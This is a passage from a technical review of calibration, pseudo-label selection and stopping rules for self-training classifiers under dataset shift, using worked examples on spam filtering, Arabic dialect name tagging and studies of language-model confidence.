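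He et al. used Desai and Durrett's datasets and found similar calibration errors for fine-tuned RoBERTa: 4.1 points on inference, 10.1 on Twitter paraphrases and 8.8 on continuations. They also tested RoBERTa before fine-tuning, by having it fill in blanked-out words, and its calibration error was only 2.7 to 7.5 points on seven collections of text. They concluded that fine-tuning makes the model lose features that had kept its confidence reasonable on varied text. The comparison is suggestive at best, because filling in a word from a whole vocabulary is a very different task from choosing among two or three labels.

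The study then tested ways to preserve what the model had learned in pretraining. In one, RoBERTa continued to be trained to fill in blanks during fine-tuning, with the original pretrained model as a guide. This cut calibration error on Twitter paraphrases from 10.1 to 1.3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged. LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of new ones, also reduced calibration error on all three target datasets, but it lowered accuracy on the source data by 2 to 4 points.

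Forgetting is probably not the whole explanation, because a method can prevent much of the overconfidence without addressing forgetting. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, does nothing specific to preserve pretraining. In He and colleagues' comparison, its error was 1.4 points on inference, against 1.2 for practising with blanks, and 1.9 points on continuations, against 5.2. Mixup did worse on the remaining target, with an error of 4.0 points against 1.3.

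The three studies are therefore compatible. Pretraining often helps calibration under shift, but fine-tuning can still leave a model overconfident, and how overconfident depends on the task and the training. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) supports the first point. It found that models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch.

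### Temperature scaling and its limits

Temperature scaling, the simplest repair for overconfidence, divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them further apart. In the "Jordan" example, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the confidence was 0.844. At T = 2 the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.629. Engineers choose T on labelled data held out from training, usually by finding the value that gives the correct labels the highest probability.

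Dividing the logits by T leaves the predicted label unchanged, so it has no effect on accuracy. It also does little to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence. The order stays the same with two labels but can change a little with more, because T affects a prediction with one close rival differently from a prediction with several weaker rivals. For example, logits of 2.5, 0 and 0 give a higher confidence than logits of 6, 4.5 and −4 when T is 1 (0.859 against 0.818), but a lower one when T is 2 (0.636 against 0.676). The procedure does not guarantee that such changes move correct predictions up the ranking.

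Choosing the temperature T requires labels, and under shift a team doing self-training has them only for the source data. Guo and colleagues state that their calibration methods assume that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Desai and Durrett showed how wrong a temperature chosen on source data can be by also finding the best temperature for each target, which requires target labels.

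| Task | Model | Best T, source | Best T, target | Target ECE before scaling | Target ECE with source T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | BERT | 1.20 | 1.41 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | BERT | 1.34 | 2.91 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.39 | 2.79 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Continuation | BERT | 0.99 | 3.61 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.10 | 2.77 | 11.9 | 11.2 |

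On the inference task, the source and target temperatures were close, and the source temperature removed about half or more of the calibration error. On the continuation task, BERT needed almost no correction on source data but a large one on target data. For the "Jordan" logits, BERT's source temperature gives a confidence of 0.85, while its target temperature gives 0.50.

Label smoothing is used during training instead. It replaces the probability of 1 assigned to the correct label with, say, 0.9, and divides the rest among the other labels. With this method, RoBERTa's calibration error on the continuation target fell from 11.9 to 2.1 points, but its calibration error on source data rose from 1.8 to 8.8. The likely reason is that label smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, which helps only where accuracy is low. Without target labels, a team cannot tell whether accuracy on its own target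 is low enough to justify lowering confidence that much.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests how much of a confidence correction carries over to changed text. It uses a histogram map, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured in its bin. Converting the test text to capitals lowered the base model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 17.0 to 26.0 points. A map fitted on the normal text reduced the error to 16.9, and one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 11.6, so the first map achieved 63% of the second's improvement. For a fine-tuned version of the model, the error on capitalised text was 20.2 points without a map, 16.0 with the first kind and 9.1 with the second, so the first achieved only 38% of the improvement. Capital letters are a mild change compared with a new dialect, since the words remain the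 same.

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) tries to avoid using target labels. It corrupts labelled source data in known ways, compares the model's outputs on the corrupted data with its outputs on the target, and uses the match to decide how much to correct. This makes sense if the corruption resembles the real shift. Random typing errors would be a poor substitute for dialect, where a correctly spelled word can have a different meaning.

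### Confidence in newer language models

Large language models still have this problem. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), which concerns models that classify text from a few examples in the prompt, describes them as generally overconfident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that temperature scaling only partly corrected overconfidence under shift in models trained on human preferences. Other work from 2026 tests ways to get a better confidence score before any such correction.

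One option is to train a separate program to predict when the model will be right. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared this with a method that needs no labels, which averages the log probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its own answer. The tests used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trained program took only the question as input and learned from 1,000 labelled examples. On multiple-choice questions like those in its training set, it had an AUROC of 0.644 to 0.676, and token probabilities had 0.650 to 0.714. On trivia questions, the trained program fell to between 0.512 and 0.564, close to chance, while token probabilities scored between 0.717 and 0.833.

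Nguyen's explanation is that the program had learned which kinds of multiple-choice question were easy, which did not help with trivia. The result is a good reason not to train a confidence predictor on source data and trust it on the target. It is weaker evidence that token probabilities still track correctness after a shift, because Nguyen did not fine-tune the language models on the multiple-choice questions. Trivia was therefore new to the trained program but not, in the same sense, to the models. The program was also a simplified version of an existing system, and a more capable one might have transferred better.

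Agreement between repeated answers is another source of confidence that needs no labels. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, ask a model each question twice and record only whether the two answers match. One pair of answers gives little information, but the share of matches across many questions with similar confidence estimates how often the model repeats its answer at that confidence level. They fit a curve that never falls as confidence rises, and use it to convert the original confidence into the expected rate of agreement. In a second version, they first train a small predictor of agreement on the model's internal values, then correct its output in the same way.

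Over 36 combinations of model and dataset, the first version reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 19.7 to 6.9 points. It did not improve ranking, as AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647. The predictor, trained on five answers per question, raised AUROC to 0.708. Asking each test question 100 times and counting matching answers gave 0.836, so the less compute-intensive methods miss much of the information in agreement between answers.

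Zollo and colleagues also fitted their corrections on one kind of data and tested them on another. The table gives the resulting ECE.

| Shift | Token probabilities | Corrected token probabilities | Corrected agreement predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between groups of languages | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Between maths datasets | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| Between question-answering datasets | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 |

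On maths, correcting the token probabilities made them worse, and a temperature fitted on source data carries the same risk. Unlike temperature scaling, a correction based on agreement between repeated answers needs no labels, so a team with plenty of unlabelled target text can fit it on the target itself. A fine-tuned tagger gives the same output every time, so the team would have to compare several taggers from separate training runs instead, which Zollo and colleagues did not test.

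Agreement between taggers is also an unreliable sign of correctness when they all make the same mistake. If every tagger learned from the same newspapers that a certain spelling means "prophet", they may all mislabel a dialect word with that spelling that means "we want", and their agreement would make the wrong label look reliable.

A third approach trains the language model to state its confidence. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues' method, the model gives one estimate before it reasons about a problem and another after it has answered. During training, the model is rewarded more the closer its first estimate is to the share of several attempts that succeed, and the closer its second is to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The training problems were all in mathematics. The table shows the second estimate on new maths problems and on three other sets of questions.

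| Test questions | ECE, 7B model | AUROC, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | AUROC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.8 | 0.806 | 2.2 | 0.797 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 9.3 | 0.585 | 2.5 | 0.731 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 8.2 | 0.809 | 11.1 | 0.857 |
| Difficult facts (SimpleQA) | 29.6 | 0.669 | 39.9 | 0.673 |

Calibration and ranking did not change together across subjects. The larger model was almost as well calibrated on science as on maths, but its ranking was worse. On trivia, its calibration was worse but its ranking was better. A team that measured only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The maths results may also be slightly too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths test to choose which version of each model to report.

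The method needs correct answers to train on, so it cannot be trained on an unlabelled target. It also did badly on SimpleQA, where both models got about 5% of the questions right. An AUROC of 0.67 is of little use at that accuracy. If a filter kept 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier example, fewer than 10% of the answers it kept would be right.

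## Choosing which predictions to keep

A team doing self-training has to decide which of the model's predictions on the target data to put in the next training set. Khalifa and colleagues tried two rules on Arabic. Threshold selection keeps every prediction whose confidence reaches a set value, τ. Fixed-size selection sorts the predictions by confidence and keeps the top S, even if their confidence is low.

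Khalifa and colleagues applied each rule to a pool of 27,000 unlabelled comments and moved the selected comments to the training set after every round. They reported results for thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 and for sizes of 50, 100 and 200, because other values did worse. With S = 100, ten rounds use 1,000 comments, less than 4% of the pool. A threshold doesn't limit the number selected, so the first round could add thousands of comments or none.

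### Both rules on ten messages

Suppose a spam filter trained on one mailbox labels ten messages in another. The last column shows its confidence after temperature scaling with T = 2.

| Message | Predicted | True | Confidence | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 0.97 | 0.85 |
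| 4 | Legitimate | Spam | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 5 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Spam | Spam | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 7 | Legitimate | Legitimate | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 8 | Spam | Spam | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 9 | Legitimate | Spam | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | Spam | Legitimate | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The filter gets seven messages right, but its average confidence is 0.875, so it is overconfident. With the original confidences, the rules give these results:

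| Rule | Kept | Coverage | Precision | Predicted classes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.90 | 1 to 6 | 60% | 83% | 5 legitimate, 1 spam |
| τ = 0.95, or S = 4 | 1 to 4 | 40% | 75% | 4 legitimate |
| S = 8 | 1 to 8 | 80% | 88% | 6 legitimate, 2 spam |

A stricter rule usually reduces the share of wrong labels, but here the share rises because the model is very confident in one of its errors (message 4). The strictest rule also keeps no spam, so the new model would learn nothing about what spam looks like in this mailbox.

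Overconfidence matters much more for threshold selection than for fixed-size selection. At T = 2, only message 1 still reaches the 0.90 threshold, so threshold selection keeps one message instead of six. Fixed-size selection keeps the same messages as before, because temperature can change the order of the messages by confidence only when there are three or more classes.

Fixed-size selection has a different weakness. It accepts predictions however low their confidence. If the model's confidences never changed, S = 4 would take messages 1 to 4 in the first round, 5 to 8 in the second, and the two remaining errors in the third. A threshold of 0.90 would have stopped after message 6. Stopping at the right time therefore matters more with a fixed size.

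### Scoring a whole sentence

A tagger assigns a separate confidence to each token, but Khalifa and colleagues added whole comments to the training set. They scored each comment by the lowest confidence among its tokens and applied either rule to that score.

This is a cautious choice because a single doubtful tag excludes a comment. Averaging the confidences would be far more lenient. If 59 tokens in a 60-token comment have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.30, the average is 0.98. The comment would pass every threshold in the study if judged by its average, but none if judged by its lowest confidence.

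Keeping a sentence only if every token passes the confidence threshold strongly biases the selection towards short sentences. Suppose each token passes with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A 10-token sentence then has an 82% chance of being kept (0.98¹⁰), and a 60-token sentence has a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰).

Fixed-size selection has the same bias toward shorter sentences. If the token confidences in a 10-token and a 60-token sentence all come from the same distribution, the lowest of the 70 is in the longer sentence six times out of seven, and the shorter one then ranks higher. The effect is probably weaker in real text, because tokens in the same sentence tend to be similar in difficulty.

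The rule can also remove names, which the tagger most needs to learn. Suppose ordinary words pass with probability 0.99 and words in names with probability 0.80. A ten-word tweet without a name then passes 90% of the time, and one with a two-word name passes 59% of the time.

A team could instead keep the long sentences and leave the doubtful tokens out of the loss. The model would still use those tokens as context for the rest of the sentence, but it would not be trained directly to label them.

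### What the filter leaves out

A model tends to be most confident on inputs that resemble its source data, so a confidence filter tends to select those inputs. Suppose half the comments in a pool are close to standard Arabic and half are heavily dialectal. If 60% of the first half and 10% of the second pass the filter, six out of seven kept comments are close to standard Arabic. Their labels may well be accurate, but the filter has removed 90% of the dialectal comments that the model was supposed to learn from.

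Something similar may have happened in the Arabic study. Khalifa and colleagues pooled 9,000 comments each from Egyptian, Gulf and Levantine Arabic and removed the dialect labels. Neither selection rule preserves that balance. The unadapted tagger did best on Gulf, so Gulf comments were probably selected more often than the others. Khalifa and colleagues suggest it did best there because Gulf overlaps heavily with standard Arabic.

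High precision in the kept set therefore doesn't show that the set is useful. A familiar city name can help the model learn the dialect words around it, but the least-confident-token rule rejects the whole comment if the model's tags for those words have low confidence.

Filtering can also favour common classes, since the model has usually seen more examples of them in training. In the mailbox example, five of the seven "legitimate" predictions reach 0.90, but only one of the three "spam" predictions does. Spam makes up 40% of the messages, 30% of the predictions and 17% of the kept set. A model trained on that set may predict spam even less often in the next round.

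### Checking the class shares

A team can look for part of this problem without labelling anything, if it has some idea of how common each class really is. Let p_k be the true share of class k in the target data, and q_k the share of pseudo-labels that name class k. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is

TV(p, q) = ½ × sum over all classes k of |p_k − q_k|

This distance cannot exceed the error rate of the pseudo-labels. If we replace the true labels of n examples with their pseudo-labels one at a time, only the wrong ones change the class counts. Each wrong pseudo-label subtracts 1 from the count of one class and adds 1 to the count of another, so the sum grows by at most 2/n and the distance by at most 1/n. After m errors, the distance is at most m/n, which is the error rate.

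Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − TV. Liu and colleagues tracked this distance during self-training for image recognition under covariate shift. The pseudo-labels' error rate kept falling, but the distance stayed at about 0.26. As long as it stays there, pseudo-label accuracy cannot rise above about 74%.

A small distance doesn't show that the labels are good, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The ten messages contain 40% spam and the filter predicts 30%, so the distance is 0.10, but the error rate is 30%. The cancellation is more extreme for the Arabic name tagger, which produced 159 false name tokens and missed 162 real ones, so its total was off by only three.

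Counting finer classes separately can reveal more errors. The same tagger labelled at least 247 tokens as people (117 correctly, and 130 that were not names at all), but only 187 tokens in the tweets belonged to people's names. From the count for people alone, we can therefore tell that the tagger made at least 60 errors.

The true shares are usually unknown. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that the distance can't be computed from unlabelled data without an assumption about the target labels, so they assume that the target shares are close to the source shares. This assumption can fail badly under label shift. Suppose 10% of messages in the source mailbox and 50% in the new one are spam, but the filter still labels only 10% of the new messages as spam. The predicted shares match the source shares, so the comparison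 shows no problem, although at least 40% of the predictions are wrong.

Rough knowledge of the target is often enough to avoid this mistake. If the assumed shares are within a distance δ of the true ones, then

error rate ≥ TV(assumed, predicted) − δ

The check also works for one class at a time. Suppose a bank knows from its call records that between 25% and 35% of complaints concern cards, and a model assigns 12% of complaints to that class. At least 13% of the model's predictions must then be wrong, regardless of the other classes' shares.

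The team should run this check on all the predictions before filtering. A filter changes both the true and the predicted mix of classes in the kept set, so a shortage of card complaints after filtering could just mean that the filter removed them. A small labelled sample is still the better test if the team can get one, because it measures accuracy directly and counts errors that cancel out in the predicted mix.

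Lu and colleagues estimate the model's error rate from its confidence and the assumed class shares. Their method gives every input a label so that the labels as a whole match those shares. Among all such assignments, it chooses the one with the highest average model probability for the assigned labels. The estimated error rate is 1 minus that average.

For the ten messages, confidence alone gives an estimated error rate of 12.5%. If the team knows that 40% are spam, the method has to label a fourth message as spam. Choosing message 9 raises the estimate least, to 16.5%, which is still far below the true 30%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method for radar, where true labels rarely arrive in time. It also uses the class shares in the training data as the reference,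 so its estimate could be wrong if targets become more or less common.

In tests on artificially corrupted images, Lu and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the distance between the predicted shares and the true ones. When the predicted shares look badly wrong, a team should therefore expect a threshold to let through more errors than the confidences suggest.

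### Selecting within each class

Selecting from each class separately is a simple way to stop common classes from crowding out the rest. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2020) did this for product reviews in *Feature Adaptation of Pre-Trained Language Models across Languages and Domains*. They grouped the reviews by predicted class, ranked each group from lowest to highest entropy, and took the next review from each group in turn until they had the number they wanted.

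Choosing four of the ten messages this way gives messages 1, 6, 2 and 8, whose predictions are all correct and evenly divided between the classes. Choosing six adds messages 3 and 10. The prediction for message 10 is wrong and is the least confident of the ten, but the rule selects it because no other "spam" prediction is left. Precision is then 83%, the same as for the six messages that pass a threshold of 0.90.

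The method selects equal numbers from each class even when the target classes are far from equal in size, although a team that roughly knows the true shares could select in those proportions instead. It can also choose only from predictions the model has made. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model almost never predicted four of the classes, so there would have been very few predictions to select for them.

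Tagging is more complicated because one comment can contain several labels. A team could group comments by the types of name they contain, but it would have to decide how to handle a comment that mentions both a person and a place.

Another option is to use a separate threshold for each class. FlexMatch and FreeMatch adapt the threshold to each class, as Kurbucz (2026) notes in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*. In the mailbox example, thresholds of 0.95 for "legitimate" and 0.80 for "spam" keep messages 1 to 4, 6 and 8. Five of the six are correct, and two are spam. A low threshold for a difficult class risks letting in errors where the model is already weakest.

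*OTTER* (2024) changes the predictions. Like Lu and colleagues' method, it labels a whole set so that the labels match stated class shares with the lowest total penalty, but its penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that label's probability. If the team states that 40% of the ten messages are spam, the method correctly relabels message 9 as spam, raising accuracy from 70% to 80%. The paper proves that the harm from wrong shares and wrong probabilities is limited by how wrong they are. Stating the wrong shares could still reduce accuracy substantially.

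### Keeping the probabilities

A team can also avoid an all-or-nothing choice by training on soft labels, which keep all of the model's probabilities. The hard label for message 9 gives "legitimate" a probability of 1, while the soft label gives it 0.70 and spam 0.30, so the error does less harm. Soft labels barely help with message 4, because the model gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.96.

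Soft labels also leave a model nothing to correct if it trains on exactly the probabilities it already produces, because the loss is already at its minimum. Zhang, Han and Wang (2023), in *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer without Parallel Corpus*, avoided this by training a copy of the model that had not yet learned the task to match the old model's probabilities. They then trained that copy on hard labels that passed a threshold.

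They also proposed a way to choose the threshold without target labels. They used the source data to measure the accuracy of the predictions that passed each threshold, and picked the threshold where the accuracy curve bent most sharply. This assumes that the curve looks similar on the target. Zhang and colleagues found that it did for their languages, but a model with many more errors on the target may have a quite different curve.

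### How much the filter adds

Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest how much the threshold matters. They trained a tagger to find names in English and adapted it to three other languages. The table shows F1 after training on soft labels and after one more round on hard labels with different thresholds.

| Language | Soft labels only | No threshold | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Chosen on source data |
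|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.22 | 76.15 | 76.38 | 76.24 | 75.87 | 76.40 |
| Spanish | 77.21 | 77.83 | 77.51 | 77.91 | 76.96 | 77.79 |
| Dutch | 81.10 | 81.05 | 82.08 | 81.77 | 81.44 | 81.62 |

Averaged over the languages, the best fixed threshold (0.9) is only about 0.3 points better than no threshold. The strictest threshold does worse than no threshold, probably because it leaves too little varied data. These differences are small enough that another training run might change the order. The comparison may also understate the effect of filtering, because even without a threshold, the method had several small classifiers label each example and discarded it if they disagreed. The model, multilingual BERT, is also old.

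*CARPRT* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering in image classification, using models that compare a picture with written descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". It used pseudo-labels to work out which of 247 phrasings of the description suited each class. Average accuracy over six datasets was 66.43% without a filter, 66.52% and 66.30% with two confidence thresholds, and 65.82% and 66.39% with two entropy filters.

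Some individual datasets showed larger effects than the averages, in both directions. The stricter confidence threshold kept about 15% of the pseudo-labels on two of the datasets. It raised accuracy on satellite images from 55.56% to 58.31%, but lowered it on textures from 48.90% to 47.45%. A team without labels could not have known in advance which result to expect. Dong and colleagues concluded that their method did not need filtering. This may not apply to self-training, because they never retrained the model on its pseudo-labels and used them only to calculate averages, where individual errors do less damage.

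Filtering can do more harm when someone uses the pseudo-labels as data in a later analysis. Suppose a classifier predicts who has a high income, and a researcher uses its labels to estimate how much more education high earners have. If 80% of the people labelled as high earners actually are, and 20% of the others are also high earners, the difference in education between the labelled groups is only 60% of the true difference, because each group contains people who belong in the other.

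Kurbucz derives the size of this effect for regressions that also control for other variables, such as age. Let h be the hard label (1 or 0) minus its average among people with the same control variables, and let s be the classifier's probability minus its average among the same people. If the probabilities are calibrated, the regression estimate approaches the true effect multiplied by

κ = average of (h × s) / average of h²

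In simulations with a true effect of 1, hard labels gave an average estimate of 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.15 at a threshold of 0.9. Using the probabilities directly gave estimates very close to 1.

Those hard labels covered everyone, since people below the threshold went into the other group. Kurbucz also tested discarding the uncertain cases, as a confidence filter does. The best of six thresholds, 0.75, kept 913 of 3,000 cases and had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.048 for the probabilities. At a threshold of 0.95, only 57 cases were left and the error was 21.9.

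Thresholding did much less harm on real census data, where the classifier was more accurate. The effect in the full data was 2.02. With 2,000 labelled records, the estimate from hard labels was too low by 0.16 on average, while the estimate from the probabilities was too high by 1.19. An ordinary regression on the labelled records alone was more accurate than either.

These results are about estimated effects, so they don't show that a threshold makes a self-trained classifier less accurate. A researcher can calculate κ from unlabelled data before running a regression to see how much a threshold would distort the result. The calculation requires calibrated probabilities, which a classifier may no longer produce on new data.

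## Retraining on the kept predictions and deciding when to stop

Once a team has a rule for choosing predictions, it has to train on them and repeat the process. In outline, the loop has six steps:

1. Fine-tune on the source data.
2. Label the target data.
3. Select predictions.
4. Add them to the training set.
5. Train again.
6. Return to step 2, or stop.

Steps 4 to 6 leave several choices open, which are easier to judge if we know how much a model can learn from a label it predicted itself.

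### How little a confident pseudo-label changes

Training adjusts the model's scores to reduce the loss. The gradient measures how the loss responds to each score. For the loss used in fine-tuning, which is called cross-entropy, the gradient has a simple form:

gradient for class k = p_k − y_k

Here p_k is the model's probability for class k. For an ordinary (hard) label, y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the direction opposite its gradient.

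Suppose a tagger gives the label "person" a probability of 0.95 for a word, and "person" becomes the pseudo-label. The gradient on the "person" score is −0.05, so training raises that score slightly. If a human had labelled the word "not a name", and the model had given that label a probability of 0.03, the gradient on its score would be −0.97, about 19 times as large.

A pseudo-label strengthens the model's existing prediction by the same small amount whether it is right or wrong. A strict threshold therefore selects the examples that change the model least. At τ = 0.95, the initial gradient from each selected label is at most 0.05 in size.

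Only other examples can correct a wrong pseudo-label. They can do this because training on one example also changes the predictions for similar ones. If several correctly labelled comments share a clue with a wrongly labelled one, their combined effect can outweigh the wrong label.

Noise can also help. If training hides some of the words in a comment, the model's confidence might fall from 0.95 to 0.60, and the gradient grows in size to −0.40. The model then learns more from the remaining words, but training still pushes it toward the pseudo-label. Mixup, which blends pairs of examples, can push the model away from the pseudo-label. If a blend is 70% "person" and 30% "not a name", and the model gives "person" a probability of 0.95, the gradient is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so training lowers the score for "person".

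Restarting from the pretrained weights removes the old model's confidence. With three labels, a new classifier starts with a probability of roughly one third for each, so the loss gradient at the pseudo-label's logit is about −0.67 for every example. A wrong label that conflicts with those of most similar examples may then be outweighed by them before the model becomes confident in it.

### The choices in each round

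Restarting from the pretrained weights requires a full round of fine-tuning, and random differences between training runs can make scores vary from one round to the next. Continuing from the current weights takes less compute and gives steadier scores, but it keeps the errors those weights contain. *Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* (2023) describes self-training with a new model in each round. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs (passes over the data) per round but did not specify whether each round began from the pretrained weights.

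Training on soft labels has no effect unless a restart, noise or some other change has altered the model's probabilities since it produced them. Hard labels always have some effect, which is largest where the model's confidence was lowest. For example, a hard label accepted at a confidence of 0.60 gives a gradient of 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 on that class's logit, and the label may well be wrong.

Source labels are worth keeping because they are the only ones people have checked and they limit how far the model can drift. Khalifa and colleagues kept them throughout. However, training on them also reinforces source rules in every round, including those that fail on the target. Pseudo-labelled examples can also soon outnumber the labelled ones. The part-of-speech tagger had roughly 245 labelled sentences, so if each round adds 100 comments, this happens after three rounds.

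A team must also decide whether pseudo-labels are permanent. In the Arabic study, the model never relabelled a comment once it was selected. This keeps the training set stable, but early errors stay in it. Predicting the labels again can correct those errors, but it can also make correct labels wrong. The quality of the first pseudo-labels matters either way. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that better pseudo-labels at the start of training improved the final image classifier.

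The team can update pseudo-labels after every batch (the small group of examples used for one training step), as Lee did, or only at the end of a round. With frequent updates, the model trains on improved labels immediately, but it also trains on new errors immediately, and nobody has a chance to inspect the labels in between. If the team waits until training has converged, the model may have memorised its wrong labels and so repeat them when it labels the same examples again.

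### One error over three rounds

The 100 comments in this example are invented. Each contains the dialect word for "we want", which the Arabic tagger mislabeled as a person because it looks like "prophet". In both cases below, the model starts with 30 confident but wrong labels for the word, and the team predicts all labels again in each round.

| Case | Round | Kept as "person" (wrong) | Kept as "not a name" (right) | Not kept |
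|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error grows | 1 | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| | 2 | 55 | 3 | 42 |
| | 3 | 85 | 0 | 15 |
| Error shrinks | 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| | 2 | 12 | 75 | 13 |
| | 3 | 2 | 95 | 3 |

The difference comes from the other comments. In the second case, the word often appears next to words that the model learned from standard Arabic, which rule out its being a name. If all the kept labels have a confidence of 0.95 and the comments are equally similar, the wrong labels exert a total push of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 in the first round. The right labels exert a total push of 0.25 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

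If the labels were permanent, the second case would turn out worse, because the 30 wrong labels would stay in the training set. Even if all the other comments later received the right label, 30% of the labels for this word would be wrong.

### Confirmation bias in experiments

In the first case, called confirmation bias, a model fits its own wrong pseudo-labels and becomes more confident in them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on a few labelled images, had it assign soft labels to the rest, and updated those labels after every epoch.

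With 500 labelled images, a batch of 100 contained only about one of them. The table shows the error rates with at least 16 labelled images in every batch, with mixup, and with both.

| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without either remedy | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

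A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had an error rate of about 44%, though it also had extra data augmentation and other protection against overfitting. Pseudo-labels without either remedy may therefore have raised the error rate.

Arazo and colleagues also found that the network became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training. Pseudo-labels may not be the only cause, because the training loss included a term that rewarded confidence directly. In one setting with 500 labels, raising this term's weight from 0.1 to 2 increased the error rate from 23% to 84%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

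The experiment had no distribution shift, so what the model learned from the extra labelled images applied reliably to the unlabelled ones. In transfer to dialect, the extra labelled examples would be in standard Arabic, where "prophet" may still be a good clue to a person's name. Adding more of them to each batch would probably help less, and could even strengthen the model's mistaken reliance on that clue in dialect.

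*Rethinking Semi-supervised Learning with Language Models* tested two self-training methods under shift, using one collection of film reviews as the source and another as the target. With 100 or 200 labelled source reviews, both methods failed, with an average F1 of about 33%. With two equally common classes, a model that gives every review the same label gets this score, so the models were probably doing this. The paper compares the result to random guessing, but guessing would give an average F1 of about 50%.

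### Stopping the loop

A loop that uses a threshold can stop when no new examples pass it, and any loop can stop when the pseudo-labels no longer change. These rules need no target labels, but they don't show that the model is right. In the example of growing error above, the pseudo-labels would also stop changing once nearly every comment had the wrong one. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (2026) rejected a measure of stability for this reason, noting that "a confidently biased model is perfectly stable".

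Khalifa and colleagues used early stopping, ending training after ten epochs without improvement. Each round had five epochs, so this probably amounted to two rounds. They do not state which labelled data they used to measure improvement. If they used their labelled dialect development data, the decision to stop depended on target labels.

The same problem arises when a team uses target labels to choose τ or S. The labels never enter the training set, so the result still counts as zero-shot transfer, but the method is no longer label-free. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) notes that such a result can serve as an upper bound on the method's performance.

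These choices can matter a lot. In the Arabic study, the base model's gain on names in dialect ranged from 1.9 to 10.0 F1 points across six settings. Picking a setting at random would give an expected gain of 5.7 points.

Researchers commonly used target labels to choose settings. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2021) examined 49 conference papers on adapting image classifiers, 35 of which had published code. The code for 30 of these chose models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and the code for three more used target labels in some other way. Six papers claimed to use one of three methods that need no target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels.

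### Choosing settings without target labels

The simplest alternative is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on source validation data. This favours models that have changed little, because the unadapted model was trained to do well on that kind of data.

The Arabic results show how much improvement this rule can miss. In the results for names, the standard tweets are the closest thing to source data. The base model did best on these tweets with τ = 0.80, which gave a gain of 6.9 points on dialect, compared with 10.0 for τ = 0.90. Self-training lowered the large model's score on standard tweets from 68.32 to 67.21, so a team following this rule would have rejected it and missed a gain of 8.1 points on dialect.

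A team can also choose settings on another labelled dataset that differs from the source in a similar way to the target. For example, it could adapt a standard Arabic tagger to Egyptian, where it has labels, and then use the setting that worked best there for Levantine. This would have worked for parts of speech, since S = 50 was the best of the six settings for Egyptian, Gulf and Levantine. But S = 50 would have been a poor choice for names, where it gained only 3.8 points. The extra dataset has to match the task as well as the kind of shift.

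Reverse validation uses the source labels differently. The team adapts a model to the target, uses its pseudo-labels to train a second model in the opposite direction, and tests that second model on the source labels. This requires twice as much training and can miss consistent errors. For example, if the first model labels every "we want" as a person, the second may learn to do the same and still do well on the source text.

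### Scores computed from unlabelled predictions

Label-free validators try to estimate which model is best from its outputs. One of the simplest is average entropy, which is low when a model is confident. The obvious danger is that it rewards confident errors. Information maximisation also rewards predictions that are spread over the classes:

IM = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

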